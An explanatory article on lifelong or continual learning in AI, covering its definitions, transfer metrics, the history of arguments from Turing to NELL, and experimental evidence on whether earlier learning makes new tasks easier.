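# Lifelong learning as a goal for AI: must an intelligent system learn many things over time?

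## What does it mean to say that a machine must learn over a lifetime?

Lifelong learning, in artificial intelligence, means that one system learns many tasks over a long period, keeps what it has learned, and uses it to learn the next task. Since about 2017, most researchers have called it continual learning. Some researchers have argued since the 1990s that a machine cannot be truly intelligent without it. Most machines do not learn this way, because their developers stop training them before putting them to use. Critics reply that many narrow systems side by side, or one very large round of training, can work just as well.

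### Training, then use

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, a number called a weight, and the weights store what the network has learned. During training, an algorithm checks the network's output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and largest round of training for a general-purpose model takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in smaller rounds. When someone later types a question, the network uses its weights to compute an answer, but the weights do not change.

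In its textbook form, training produces one function from one data set. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) describe this method in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* before departing from it. The developer collects n examples, each pairing an input x with the right output y, such as an email with the label "spam" or "not spam". Training looks for the function f that minimizes the average error, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and learning ends when the error is low enough. The method assumes that every example comes independently from one fixed source, which amounts to assuming a single task that never changes.

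Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on an enormous range of subjects, but they too stop learning. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A frozen model's weights no longer change once it is in use. Its developer may gather feedback and train a successor, but each version stays fixed while people work with it. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a physician, who improves with every patient. A program that reads medical scans gets worse when it moves to a hospital with different scanners, and it cannot correct itself.

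Developers have reasons to freeze a model's weights after training. Changing the weights for a new task tends to damage performance on old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason current language models are largely static. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, add the cost of training equipment and of a new round of safety tests after every update. Some products fall between a frozen model and one that keeps learning. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, turns its users' reactions into training signals and can produce a new version of its model about every five hours. This is still frequent retraining for one line of work, and whether practice at one kind of task helps the model with the next is a separate question.

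### One assistant, five jobs

Suppose an office wants a software assistant to do five jobs, which come up one after another over a year: flagging urgent mail, spotting requests that need a meeting, checking expense claims, drafting replies to customers, and writing minutes. Each job is a task with its own examples and measure of success.

The office could train five separate models, each from scratch. Chen and Liu call this isolated learning in their textbook *Lifelong Machine Learning* (second edition, 2018). The mail model may have learned which colleagues work in finance and how people in this office phrase a complaint, but the expenses model can't use any of this and must learn it again from its own examples.

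The office could instead wait until it has examples of all five jobs, pool them, and train one model on the whole pool, which is called joint training. The model can learn what the jobs have in common just once, and learning one job doesn't overwrite another because examples of all five are present throughout training. But to add a sixth job, the office must add its examples to the pool and train again, which requires that it has kept the old data and can pay for another run.

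A lifelong learner takes on tasks one after another. Ideally, when it reaches the third, it still does the first two well and needs fewer examples than a system starting from scratch. Ordinary training does not achieve this, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato showed with twenty small tasks, each made up of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. A network that saw all the examples in shuffled order reached an average accuracy of 83 per cent, while the same kind of network reached 53 per cent when given the tasks in sequence. With five passes over each task instead of one, the shuffled figure rose to 89 per cent and the sequential figure fell to 43. Their own method stores some old examples and blocks changes that would worsen performance on them. It reached 86 per cent after a single pass through the tasks in sequence.

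### What counts as lifelong learning

*Lifelong Machine Learning Systems* (Silver, Yang and Li, 2013) gives the definition that many later writers start from. Under this definition, a lifelong learner can learn many tasks, from one or more fields, over its lifetime. It retains what it has learned "efficiently and effectively" and uses that knowledge to learn new tasks more efficiently and effectively.

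Retention is effective if storing something new does not make old knowledge less accurate; ideally, related old knowledge improves. It is efficient if the system avoids storing the same thing twice, since its memory is finite. Learning is effective if the system does at least as well on the new task as it would have using only that task's examples, and efficient if it takes no more computing time than learning the task from scratch. These requirements are demanding, and Silver and colleagues admit that researchers had rarely seen a saving in computing time, because searching through old knowledge also takes computation.

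Silver and colleagues explain why old knowledge helps by pointing to inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose the assistant has seen ten expense claims, and the office refused three of them. All three were for more than 200 euros and arrived on a Friday. A rule about amounts and a rule about Fridays fit the examples equally well. The assistant needs some other basis for choosing between them, which could well come from experience of how offices work.

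Later definitions differ. Chen and Liu add that the system should find new tasks for itself and keep improving while it works. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) instead emphasizes growing competence in a changing world, whether the change brings new kinds of work or new facts about the old kind. It also leaves open where the learning happens. An update may change the model's weights, its standing instructions, or an external memory of notes and files that the model writes and reads while its weights stay fixed.

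The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses a narrower definition that counts only changes to a model's weights as learning. Suppose an assistant writes "contracts go to the legal team first" in a notebook and consults it next time. A wider definition would count this as continual learning, but the Initiative's would not, because the weights stay the same. The 2013 definition favours the wider reading, since Silver and colleagues accept stored examples as retained knowledge.

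### Four claims that often travel together

Advocates of lifelong learning make several claims for it, sometimes within a few pages, and evidence against one is not always evidence against the others.

The mildest claim is that lifelong learning is useful. Chen and Liu came to this view at a start-up that analysed customers' opinions of products. They noticed that words of praise and complaint recur from one product to the next, as do features such as price and battery, so there was less to learn with each new product. A fair comparison could count against the claim if it showed that a system that had learned earlier tasks learned new ones no faster and no better than a system that hadn't, or that joint training gave the same result for less money. One bad result would only narrow the claim, though, and Chen and Liu grant that what a system learns from loan applications is hard to use in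 health care.

A much stronger claim is that no system can reach general ability, meaning competence across roughly the range of work that people do, unless it learns over a lifetime. Chen and Liu say only that reaching general ability is "unlikely" without lifelong learning. Showing that lifelong learning is useful does not show that it is necessary, because something else might work in its place. A system that did the whole range of work and learned nothing after its training would refute the stronger claim.

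One experiment with external memory suggests that a model can learn over time without changing its weights. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the memory system they tested, gave a model with fixed weights 97 customer-service tasks from a simulated bank, four times each. After each attempt, the model wrote itself a rule for next time. When it learned only whether it had succeeded, its success rate rose to 1.6 times that of the same model without the memory. When it also received the correct steps after a failure, the figure was 2.6 times. The result is consistent with lifelong learning in the 2013 sense, since the model retained something in its notes and used it. But it is weak evidence of general ability, because the tasks were repeated and the corrections contained their solutions, so a good part of the gain may be plain recall.

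Chen and Liu also write that a system without lifelong learning "cannot be considered truly intelligent". This is a claim about what a word means, so no test score can settle it. A clear case of something that people would call intelligent even though it had stopped learning would count against it, as would a good argument that intelligence lies in what a system can do now. If "general intelligence" includes lifelong learning by definition, no frozen system can be a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires lifelong learning, however capable the system is, and that claim is no longer a prediction about machines.

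Finally, some researchers hold that we won't understand learning, in people or in computers, until someone builds a program that learns many kinds of things over years. This could be true even if systems that no longer learn outperformed people at every job. A good theory of learning developed without such a program would count against the claim. A working lifelong learner that its builders couldn't explain would not refute it, since the claim is only that building one is necessary for understanding, but would remove most of the reason to care about it.

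### Keeping score

Usefulness is the easiest of these to test, and Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced the usual way to measure it. After each stage of training, the researcher tests the system on every task, including those it has not yet trained on, and records the results in a table. R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training stage i. Row 0 holds the scores before any training.

This example uses invented numbers for the assistant's first three jobs. Each job is a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a message is urgent, so an untrained system scores 50 per cent by guessing.

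| | Task 1: urgent mail | Task 2: meeting requests | Task 3: expense claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After stage 1 | 90 | 60 | 55 |
| After stage 2 | 70 | 90 | 65 |
| After stage 3 | 60 | 80 | 90 |

Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks. For every task except the last, take the accuracy at the very end, subtract the accuracy just after the system learned that task, and average the differences. With T tasks:

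Backward transfer = the sum of R(T,j) − R(j,j) for j = 1 to T−1, divided by T−1

Urgent mail fell from 90 to 60, a change of −30. Meeting requests fell from 90 to 80, a change of −10. The average change is −20. Catastrophic forgetting appears in the table as a large negative value like this one.

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on tasks still to come. For every task except the first, take the accuracy just before its own training begins and subtract the accuracy before any training at all:

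Forward transfer = the sum of R(j−1,j) − R(0,j) for j = 2 to T, divided by T−1

When their turn came, the assistant scored 60 on meeting requests, 10 points above the start, and 65 on expense claims, 15 points above. The average gain is 12.5 points. The assistant therefore benefits from its past even though it forgets a good deal. It has a head start on expense claims by the time it reaches them, but it has already lost 20 points on urgent mail.

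The choice of row 0 affects forward transfer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used the accuracy of a network with random weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* uses the accuracy of the model before its first update. This is a very different starting point for a language model, which may already score 80 on expense claims. Forward transfer then measures only what the sequence of tasks added to the original training.

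A head start also doesn't quite meet the 2013 definition, which is about how easily a system learns a new task. Two assistants could both begin expense claims at 65 and reach 90, and the table would look the same even if one needed ten examples and the other a thousand. The table also doesn't include a fresh model trained on expense claims alone, which might have reached 90 just as easily. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, therefore measured ease of learning directly. Before each new task, they froze the features the network had learned so far, trained a simple temporary classifier on them with a few examples per category, and recorded its accuracy. In their image-recognition tests, networks that had forgotten less generally did better on this measure.

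## Who first argued for it, and on what grounds?

Researchers recommended teaching machines step by step long before anyone could measure the results. Their early reasons were practical, since writing an intelligent program by hand would take too long and a robot that learned every task from scratch would spend all its working time practising. The claim that a machine cannot be intelligent without lifelong learning came later and depends on more assumptions.

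### Turing's child machine and Solomonoff's lessons

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked how anyone could program a computer to pass for a person in a typed conversation. He guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate would need fifty years, provided they discarded none of their work. Turing concluded that a faster method seemed desirable.

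Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped this would make it easy to program. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. This process resembles evolution but should be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a fix. Rewards and punishments alone would carry too little information, so the teacher would also need to give instructions in some language. Turing had tried to teach one such machine, but admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

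Turing argued that teaching a machine would save labour. He assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a child, which is less than writing out an adult mind by hand. His argument doesn't require the machine to keep learning once its education is over, because a machine that stopped learning at an adult's level could still hold the conversation.

Ray Solomonoff, who had worked out a general mathematical theory of prediction in the 1960s, treated education as a way to make searching for solutions easier. His *Abstracts of Selected Publications* summarises a 1989 design in which a machine starts with a few concepts and works through a planned sequence of problems, each harder than the last. According to later summaries, the machine keeps a set of problem-solving techniques and estimates how likely each one is to work on a given problem. After solving a problem, it revises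 both the techniques and the estimates to better direct its next search.

The order of the problems matters because the time a blind search takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Suppose a solution is a chain of six steps, and the machine can choose from ten basic steps at each point, which gives a million possible chains. If the machine has already learned two useful three-step combinations from easier problems, it can treat each combination as a single step. It then has twelve steps to choose from and needs only two of them, so there are 144 chains to try.

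Solomonoff also hoped that such training would overcome the brittleness of expert systems, the narrowly specialised programs of the time. But somebody has to write the lessons, which brings back some of the labour Turing had hoped to avoid. Solomonoff called the training sequence perhaps the most critical component, and conceded that for some versions of the search, designing it could become as difficult as teaching people.

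### Robots that cannot afford to start over

Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell, who worked together at Carnegie Mellon University, named the idea "lifelong learning". They were using the term by September 1994, though Chen and Liu date the concept to around 1995. In *Learning One More Thing* (1994), Thrun and Mitchell complained that most research studied learners with one isolated task, and proposed studying learners that meet many related tasks over a lifetime.

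Thrun (1994), in *A Lifelong Learning Perspective for Mobile Robot Control*, gives the robotics argument in full. A robot's designer rarely knows everything about the building it will work in or the jobs it will do. Coding what the designer does know takes a great deal of time, and even with a good model of the robot and its surroundings, working out how to control it can take too much computation. These are reasons to let the robot learn. But a robot needs more examples the harder the task is and the less it knows beforehand, and robots are slow, so each example takes a long time to collect. Thrun therefore proposes reusing what the robot learns across tasks. Because its tasks all involve the same body and often the same surroundings, what it learns about how its sensors behave, or what happens when it turns left, stays useful when the task changes.

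Thrun tested this on Xavier, a mobile robot with 24 sonar sensors, a laser range finder and a camera. Xavier had to find its way to a marked spot in a laboratory. It chose one of seven movements every three seconds and received a reward or a penalty only at the end of an attempt. Thrun had already trained small neural networks to predict what the sensors would read after each movement. The learning program used these predictions to estimate how the value of a movement would have changed if, for example, the marker had been slightly further to the left. The robot could then learn something about many similar situations from one attempt. The program gave these estimates less weight wherever the networks had predicted badly.

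With the prediction networks, Xavier learned to reach a fixed target in fewer than 19 attempts, compared with 24 without them. When the target could be anywhere, it needed 25 attempts instead of 35. These savings are modest and come from only seven experiments. The networks had also learned from up to 3,000 examples, taken from some 700 earlier attempts. If Thrun had collected those examples on purpose, then at five to ten attempts saved per task, Xavier would have had to learn roughly 70 to 140 tasks to make up for the earlier attempts. Thrun answers that nearly all the examples were a by-product of other experiments with the robot. That is a fair answer for a machine with a long working life, which produces such data anyway.

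Oddly, though, Thrun trained the prediction networks first and froze them while the robot learned to navigate, so the knowledge it carried over to the new task was fixed. Xavier benefited from its earlier learning, but the experiment did not require it to keep updating its knowledge of itself.

In *Lifelong Robot Learning*, Thrun and Mitchell (1995) drew a stronger conclusion from work with another robot, a HERO-2000 that navigated unfamiliar indoor spaces and fetched objects. They called transfer "essential if robots are to learn control with moderate learning times" in complex settings. Their claim is about what is practical for a slow robot in such settings, so a faster robot or more easily collected data would weaken it.

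*Learning One More Thing* also applied lifelong learning outside robotics, to sorting examples into two categories. In *Lifelong Learning*, Thrun (1995) likewise has a learner use its earlier tasks so that it needs fewer examples for the next one. The hope of saving data is the same as in robotics, but there is less reason to expect it to work. A robot's tasks are bound to have something in common because the same body carries them out, whereas two sorting tasks may have nothing in common. The 1994 framework simply assumes that the tasks are related.

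### Learning with no last task

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Austin, *Continual Learning in Reinforcement Environments*, Mark Ring (1994) defined continual learning as the constant development of complex behaviours "with no final end in mind". Each new skill is built from earlier ones, so Ring concluded that the learner should build its skills in layers. Ring's program, CHILD, grew its own neural network as it learned, and it could extend a skill in the same way it had first built it.

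In simulations, CHILD learned tasks in which its current sensor readings were not enough to determine the right move. It then applied those skills to similar but more complicated tasks, which it learned even faster. Ring also reported that the underlying algorithm learned some standard problems more than a hundred times faster than competing networks. That result compares algorithms on individual problems, so it is not evidence that learning many tasks in a row is a good idea.

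Ring's case rests on the view that complex skills consist of simpler ones, and does not depend on hardware being slow. Ring also changed the goal. Unlike Turing's machine, which could finish its education, Ring's continual learner never finishes, because there is no final list of tasks.

In 2001, the journal *Science* published *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, by Weng, McClelland and five other researchers from computer science, neuroscience and psychology. They criticised the way engineers usually built intelligent machines. An engineer picks a task, decides how to represent it, writes a program around that design and runs it. If the program learns, it only adjusts numbers within the engineer's design. The researchers wanted engineers to write a general "developmental program" instead, switch the robot on at "birth", and let people raise it by interacting with it.

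One of their reasons was that programmers cannot know what jobs a robot's future owners will want to teach it, so a program written for particular tasks is not enough. They also held, like Ring, that complex skills depend on simpler ones, so a robot that has not learned to hold a pen cannot learn to write. And they expected general principles of development to be simpler than the world. The light that reaches one pixel of a camera depends on the lighting, the shape and surface of the object, the angle and the camera. An engineer who tries to work all this out by hand for vision, then speech, then language, will never finish.

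Weng and colleagues cited work in which experimenters connected the optic nerves of young ferrets to the brain's hearing pathway. The animals learned to perform visual tasks with the part of the brain that normally handles sound, which suggests that some learning rules work for more than one sense. Weng and colleagues also described SAIL, a robot whose trainers encouraged or discouraged it with "good" and "bad" buttons. After a person had pushed it along the corridors of a large building, it could steer itself through similar ones. Both cases support the idea that one general learning process can produce several abilities, but they don't show that a machine could not get those abilities some other way.

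The article nevertheless reports that "to be truly intelligent, machines need autonomous mental development", with a reference to earlier work by Weng as its only direct support. The claim is tempting if one assumes that an intelligent machine must be able to take up jobs nobody foresaw, an assumption the robotics argument never needed. On that view, a machine built for a fixed list of tasks is not truly intelligent, no matter how well it performs them.

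### The case for a research field

By 2013, researchers had tried many parts of the idea under different names. Silver and colleagues wrote their position paper to persuade the field to study whole systems that learn over a lifetime. They called this "a logical next step in machine learning research" and gave four reasons for it.

The deepest argument from Silver and colleagues concerns inductive bias. By the 1990s, researchers had largely accepted that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. A learner therefore needs a bias suited to the problems it will meet, and knowledge from earlier tasks can provide one. Silver and colleagues also expected the work to advance the theory of how machines should store common background knowledge, and named NELL, a program that reads the web every day, as an early example. For practical uses, they pointed to robots in space or under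 the sea, which must work for long periods in varied conditions, and to software on phones and the web, which must learn related tasks from a few examples. Finally, they argued that computers had become powerful enough for lifelong learning. Google had just used 1,000 computers with 16 cores each to train a very large neural network to find features in images without labels.

The argument from inductive bias is good, but it shows only that a learner needs prior knowledge from somewhere. An engineer can build that knowledge in, or the learner might get it from one large pool of data, as the Google network did. The hoped-for theory and the applications are reasons to expect the research to be useful, while faster computers only make it feasible. Silver and colleagues claim no more than this, and they do not say that a machine needs lifelong learning to be intelligent.

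Silver and colleagues then answer two objections to putting more effort into the field. One is that researchers should work out the fundamental theory of learning and leave building systems to engineers. They reply that any learning agent would seem to need to keep and transfer knowledge, so these needs should narrow which learning methods are worth studying. This reply partly succeeds. It gives a plausible way for work on systems to inform theory, since it would rule out methods that cannot reuse what they have learned. But it assumes that every learning agent should reuse its knowledge, which a researcher content with isolated learning has no reason to accept.

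The other objection is that the research takes too much effort. Silver and colleagues themselves estimate that testing a system on sequences of tasks takes about ten times as much experimental work. They answer that difficulty makes the research neither impossible nor irrelevant, and that shared software and methods will reduce the work as more people join in. This doesn't really meet the objection, because a sceptic could accept that the research is possible and still think that ten times the effort would achieve more elsewhere. The point about shared tools is a forecast, and a slightly circular one, because the tools depend on people joining a field whose workload puts them off.

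Developments over the next five years gave the sceptics some support. In 2018, Chen and Liu wrote that research on lifelong learning had "not been extensive", partly because the field did not favour systems made of several components. Researchers had done far more work on transfer between two or a few similar tasks, which Chen and Liu attributed partly to its needing fewer tasks and data sets.

Silver and colleagues don't address a more basic objection, that a separate, well-made program for each job is enough. Someone could accept everything they say about bias and cost and still hold this view.

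### From saving labels to "truly intelligent"

Chen and Liu also argue from scarce data, but the bottleneck is people instead of robots, because people have to label the examples a program learns from. An online shop may sell hundreds of thousands of products, most with few reviews, and labels for one product often mislead for another. For example, "quiet" is praise for a car but a complaint about an earphone. People can't label enough examples for every possible task, and they would never finish because the world keeps changing.

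Chen and Liu contrast this with how people learn. Someone who has never seen a labelled film review can still tell a good review from a bad one, having heard people praise and criticise things for years. But if that person knew no Arabic and had no translator, 2,000 labelled Arabic reviews would probably not be enough for them to learn to classify new ones. The comparison makes a strong case for prior knowledge, but it doesn't show that a learner must gather that knowledge one task after another, since a program that had learned Arabic in a single round of training would pass the same test.

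The first edition of their book appeared in 2016. According to its description, isolated learning "has been very successful" on narrow, well-defined tasks, but a system unable to accumulate knowledge and use it to learn more "will probably never be truly intelligent". The second edition omits "probably". In slides for a keynote talk, Liu (2019) wrote that a system without lifelong learning will never reach human-level intelligence or artificial general intelligence. Liu's research page at the University of Illinois at Chicago, *Lifelong and Continual Learning*, makes the strongest claim, that a system without the ability "is never intelligent", though the reasons given for these claims vary much less than their wording.

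In *Learning on the Job: Online Lifelong and Continual Learning* (2020), Liu later proposed how a system might meet the second edition's demand that it keep learning on the job. The system would collect its own training data and learn from them without interrupting its work. A robot that greets hotel guests would spot a stranger, ask for a name, take some pictures and recognise the guest next time. A self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar black patch on the road could watch the cars ahead drive over it safely and infer that it is harmless. Liu argues that this is necessary because nobody can list in advance everything a person may say or a car may meet. Liu also says that people learn about 70 per cent of their knowledge on the job, but names no study, so the figure is weak evidence. Liu writes that it is "hard to imagine" a truly intelligent system without these abilities, which is milder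 wording than the keynote's.

Thrun and Mitchell argued that a robot that keeps its knowledge should learn later tasks with fewer trials. They needed only two premises, that examples are hard to collect and that a robot's tasks have something in common. The stronger conclusion, that a machine without lifelong learning can never be truly intelligent, also requires that new tasks keep arriving, that nobody can foresee them, and that true intelligence includes coping with them. Ring had already made the first of these assumptions, and Weng and colleagues added the other two.

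The conclusion also requires that a machine cannot get the knowledge it needs in any other way, such as one broad round of training before it starts work. Chen and Liu argue at length that people cannot label data for every task separately, but that is a different point. Otherwise they rely on the example of human beings, who never learn in isolation. Yet in a footnote to their definition, they observe that people cannot learn by optimising over huge data sets, or remember as much as a machine can. If machines can learn in a way that people cannot, the human example does not show that machines must learn as people do.

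## Does having learned many things make the next one easier?

The case for lifelong learning rests on the premise that learning earlier tasks helps with new ones. Experiments from the 1990s mostly support this, though how much it helped varied with the method, the amount of new data and how much the tasks had in common. In most of these experiments, the learner also had all its earlier data available at once, so they are better evidence for learning many tasks than for learning them one after another.

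### Why a learner needs a bias

Suppose the office assistant judges expense claims by three yes-or-no facts: whether the claim exceeds 200 euros, whether it arrived on a Friday, and whether the receipt is missing. That makes eight kinds of claim and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules about which kinds to refuse. The assistant has seen the office's decision on seven of the eight kinds. Two rules still fit those decisions, and they disagree about the eighth kind. If all 256 rules were equally likely at first, the assistant's guess about the eighth kind would be right half the time, whatever method it used.

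No-free-lunch theorems make the same point about learning in general. In the version by Wolpert and Macready that *Meta-Learning Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) summarises, no learning algorithm does better than any other on average across all possible tasks. An algorithm can do better on the tasks people care about only by doing worse on others, such as tasks with no pattern in them. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this as a formula in which performance depends on how well two lists of numbers match, each with one entry for every function the algorithm might have to learn. One list reflects which functions the algorithm favours, and the other reflects how likely each function is. Trying several algorithms and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples does not avoid this limit, because that procedure is itself a learning algorithm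 that favours some functions over others.

The theorems give no method for finding a suitable bias. Engineers usually supply one by hand. Baxter notes in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011) that this limits the learner to what an expert knows and can pass on. The learner might also get a bias from earlier tasks. If the assistant has learned from its other jobs that the day of the week never matters in this office, it can drop every rule that mentions Fridays. That leaves only 16 rules, and four well-chosen claims are enough to identify the right one.

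The assistant has to assume, though, that what held for its earlier jobs also holds for expenses. Thrun argues more generally that a learner needs a bias to learn its bias, and that if nothing connects the tasks, past experience will help only by chance.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, question how much the theorems matter in practice. The theorems average over all possible data sets, nearly all of which are patternless. Real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short computer program could generate them. Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns, and show that networks designed for images can compress data from seemingly unrelated fields. A general bias towards simplicity therefore provides some of the help that advocates of lifelong learning attribute to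 earlier tasks. It can't provide all of it, because rival rules, such as those about amounts and Fridays, can be equally simple.

### One picture of a shoe

Thrun's *Is Learning The n-th Thing Any Easier Than Learning The First?* tested the premise directly in 1995, using 100 colour photographs of each of seven objects against white cardboard. The object's position and angle varied, and in half of the pictures the light had also moved. Thrun shrank each picture to ten by ten pixels, which made many of them hard for a person to recognise.

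The new task was to tell a shoe from a pair of sunglasses after seeing one picture of each. Past experience consisted of 100 pictures each of a bottle, a hat, a hammer, a drinks can and a book. None of these showed a shoe or sunglasses, so any benefit had to come from something more general, such as how an object's appearance changes when it turns. Thrun ran each test 100 times. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent.

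Three standard methods did not use the earlier pictures. Nearest neighbour gives a new picture the label of the most similar training picture. Shepard's method averages the labels of all the training pictures, counting similar ones more heavily. Back-propagation, the usual way to train a neural network, traces the error at the output back through the layers to calculate how to change each weight.

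Four other methods used the earlier pictures:

- Learned description: a network learned to redescribe pictures so that two views of one object came out similar, and Shepard's method then worked on the new descriptions.
- Learned comparison: a network learned to judge whether two pictures show the same object, and its verdict replaced ordinary similarity.
- Explanation-based learning: a fresh network learned the shoe and the sunglasses by back-propagation, while the comparison network estimated which changes to a picture should affect the answer. A change of colour might matter where a change of brightness does not.
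- Learning with hints: a single network trained on all the objects together, with a separate output for each, so that they could share features.

| Method | Uses earlier objects | Accuracy with 2 pictures (%) | Accuracy with 20 pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | no | 60.4 | 81.0 |
| Shepard's method | no | 60.4 | 70.5 |
| Back-propagation | no | 59.7 | 88.4 |
| Learned description | yes | 74.4 | 81.7 |
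| Learned comparison | yes | 75.2 | 87.3 |
| Explanation-based learning | yes | 74.8 | 90.8 |
| Learning with hints | yes | 62.1 | not available |

With one picture of each object, three of the transfer methods beat the standard ones by about 15 points. Thrun concluded that transferring knowledge at all mattered most. Learning with hints doesn't fit that conclusion, since it used the same past experience and barely beat nearest neighbour. The three successful methods all trained a network on what makes two pictures show the same object, which the new task required. Learning with hints left the network to learn this without being trained on it directly. Results also varied widely between runs. The standard deviation was almost 19 points for learned description and learned comparison, so a single run could easily have done no better than a standard method.

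The advantage shrank as the number of new pictures grew. Explanation-based learning led plain back-propagation by 15.1 points with two pictures and by 2.4 with twenty. At twenty, plain back-propagation was ahead of the other two transfer methods. Shepard's method still gained 11 points from learned descriptions, probably because it makes poor use of extra pictures without them.

In a longer report on the same experiment, Thrun varied the number of earlier objects. Explanation-based learning scored 73.9 per cent with two of them and 74.8 with all five, so nearly all the benefit came from the first two. Learned comparison improved more, from roughly 65 per cent to 75.2. These results give little support to the idea that a learner that had already learned hundreds of tasks would keep finding each new one easier.

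Thrun also calculated how large the benefit could be in an idealised case. Suppose the learner considers 100 properties that its tasks might share, such as "turning the object never changes the answer". Each property holds for 1 per cent of all possible rules, and three of them hold for every task the learner will meet. Once the learner knows which three, it can discard all but one in a million rules before seeing any new examples. With ten earlier tasks to check against, the chance of discarding the right rule is at most one in 10¹⁴. But the calculation assumes the properties are independent and the learner can check each one without error, which Thrun concedes is somewhat unrealistic.

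### How many examples related tasks can save

Baxter worked out a more general version of this argument in the mid-1990s, in *Learning Model Bias* (2019), whose online copy is much newer than the work itself. The learner is a neural network in two parts. The first part turns the input into a set of features that all the tasks share, and the second is a small separate output section for each task. If the learner trains on n such tasks together, the number of examples it needs for each one grows in proportion to

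a + b/n

where a is the cost of learning one task when the right features are already known, and b is the cost of learning the features. The tasks split b between them, but each one pays a in full.

Suppose a is 10 and b is 1,000. These figures only illustrate the formula's shape, because it gives orders of magnitude rather than exact counts.

| Number of related tasks | Examples per task | Total, learned together | Total, learned separately |
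|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,010 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 110 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 101,000 |

After that, a new task from the same family needs only about ten examples, because the system has already learned the features. This is the benefit that lifelong learning promises. For tasks with yes-or-no answers and simple threshold networks, Baxter also proved a lower bound of nearly the same form as the upper bound, so no algorithm could avoid the b/n term in general.

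The benefit of learning tasks together depends on how much of the network they share. If most of the weights are in the shared part, learning n tasks together can cut the examples needed per task almost n-fold. If most are in the separate output sections, the reduction is close to zero, because most of what the network must learn is specific to each task.

The result assumes that one set of features suits every task and that tasks are drawn at random from a single fixed source, so that future tasks resemble past ones. Both assumptions may fail for an assistant that moves from expense claims to laboratory safety. To guarantee that the features will suit a new task, the theorem also requires a number of earlier tasks proportional to b, roughly a thousand in this example. Baxter expected real learners to need far fewer, and reported that features learned from 400 Japanese characters were good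 enough to classify about 2,600 others.

A small experiment in *Learning Model Bias* shows why one task is a poor source of bias. The inputs were strings of ten binary digits containing between one and four 1s, and in every task the right answer depended only on the number of 1s. A network trained on a single task with 131 examples learned it perfectly. But its features did not separate strings with two, three and four 1s, because the task had never required it, so they would have helped little with the next task. A network trained on 13 tasks, with 31 examples of each, separated all four groups cleanly.

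### When earlier learning gets in the way

Sometimes earlier learning makes a new task harder, which is called negative transfer. In Chen and Liu's example from product reviews, "quiet" is praise for a car but a complaint about earphones. A program that has learned the word from car reviews starts on earphone reviews biased toward the wrong answer, and could do worse than a program with no bias.

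Whether such a mistake lasts depends on how the learner uses its old knowledge. Thrun tried the shoe task with an untrained comparison network. Learned comparison, which relies entirely on that network, fell to 50 per cent, ten points below plain nearest neighbour. A bad comparison network may even fail to match two identical pictures, and no number of new examples will correct that. Explanation-based learning scored 60.7 per cent with the same network, about the same as back-propagation alone, because new examples can override the network's errors.

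A learner could avoid negative transfer by using only related tasks, if it could identify them. Baxter notes that it is often unclear whether a task belongs to a family, although it is usually clear whether an example belongs to a task. Tasks that involve recognizing different faces clearly belong together, but two medical diagnosis tasks may not, even when doctors use the same laboratory tests for both. Putting too many tasks into one family can harm learning on all of them, and Baxter left the automatic detection of relatedness to later research.

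### NELL, the program that read the web

These experiments involved a handful of tasks, or a few hundred very similar ones. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University attempted something much closer to lifelong learning with NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner. It began reading web pages in January 2010 and ran day and night for years.

In the 2017 slides *Never Ending Language Learning*, Mitchell states the project's thesis that people will "never really understand learning" without first building a machine that spends years picking up a wide variety of knowledge and skills, one stage after another, and gets better at learning along the way. In another talk, *Raising a Computer*, Mitchell extends the thesis to understanding intelligence and calls raising such machines "a good path toward strong AI". This is a weaker claim than Liu's that a system without lifelong learning is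 never intelligent, because a good path need not be the only one.

Mitchell's NELL team had few earlier systems to build on. One was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. It invented concepts and then used them to build more complicated ones. Lenat decided that it would soon reach a plateau, so he never ran it for long. The NELL team aimed in part to avoid such plateaus.

The team defined a never-ending learning problem as a pair, (L, C). L is a set of learning tasks, each consisting of a function to learn, a measure of performance and a kind of experience to learn from. C is a set of coupling constraints, each of which measures how well the solutions to two or more tasks fit together. Over time, the learner should get better at the individual tasks and at satisfying the constraints. A robot, for example, might learn both to choose actions that lead to a goal and to predict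 what each action will do. The constraint is that the chosen actions should reach the goal according to the predictions, so progress on either task exposes mistakes in the other.

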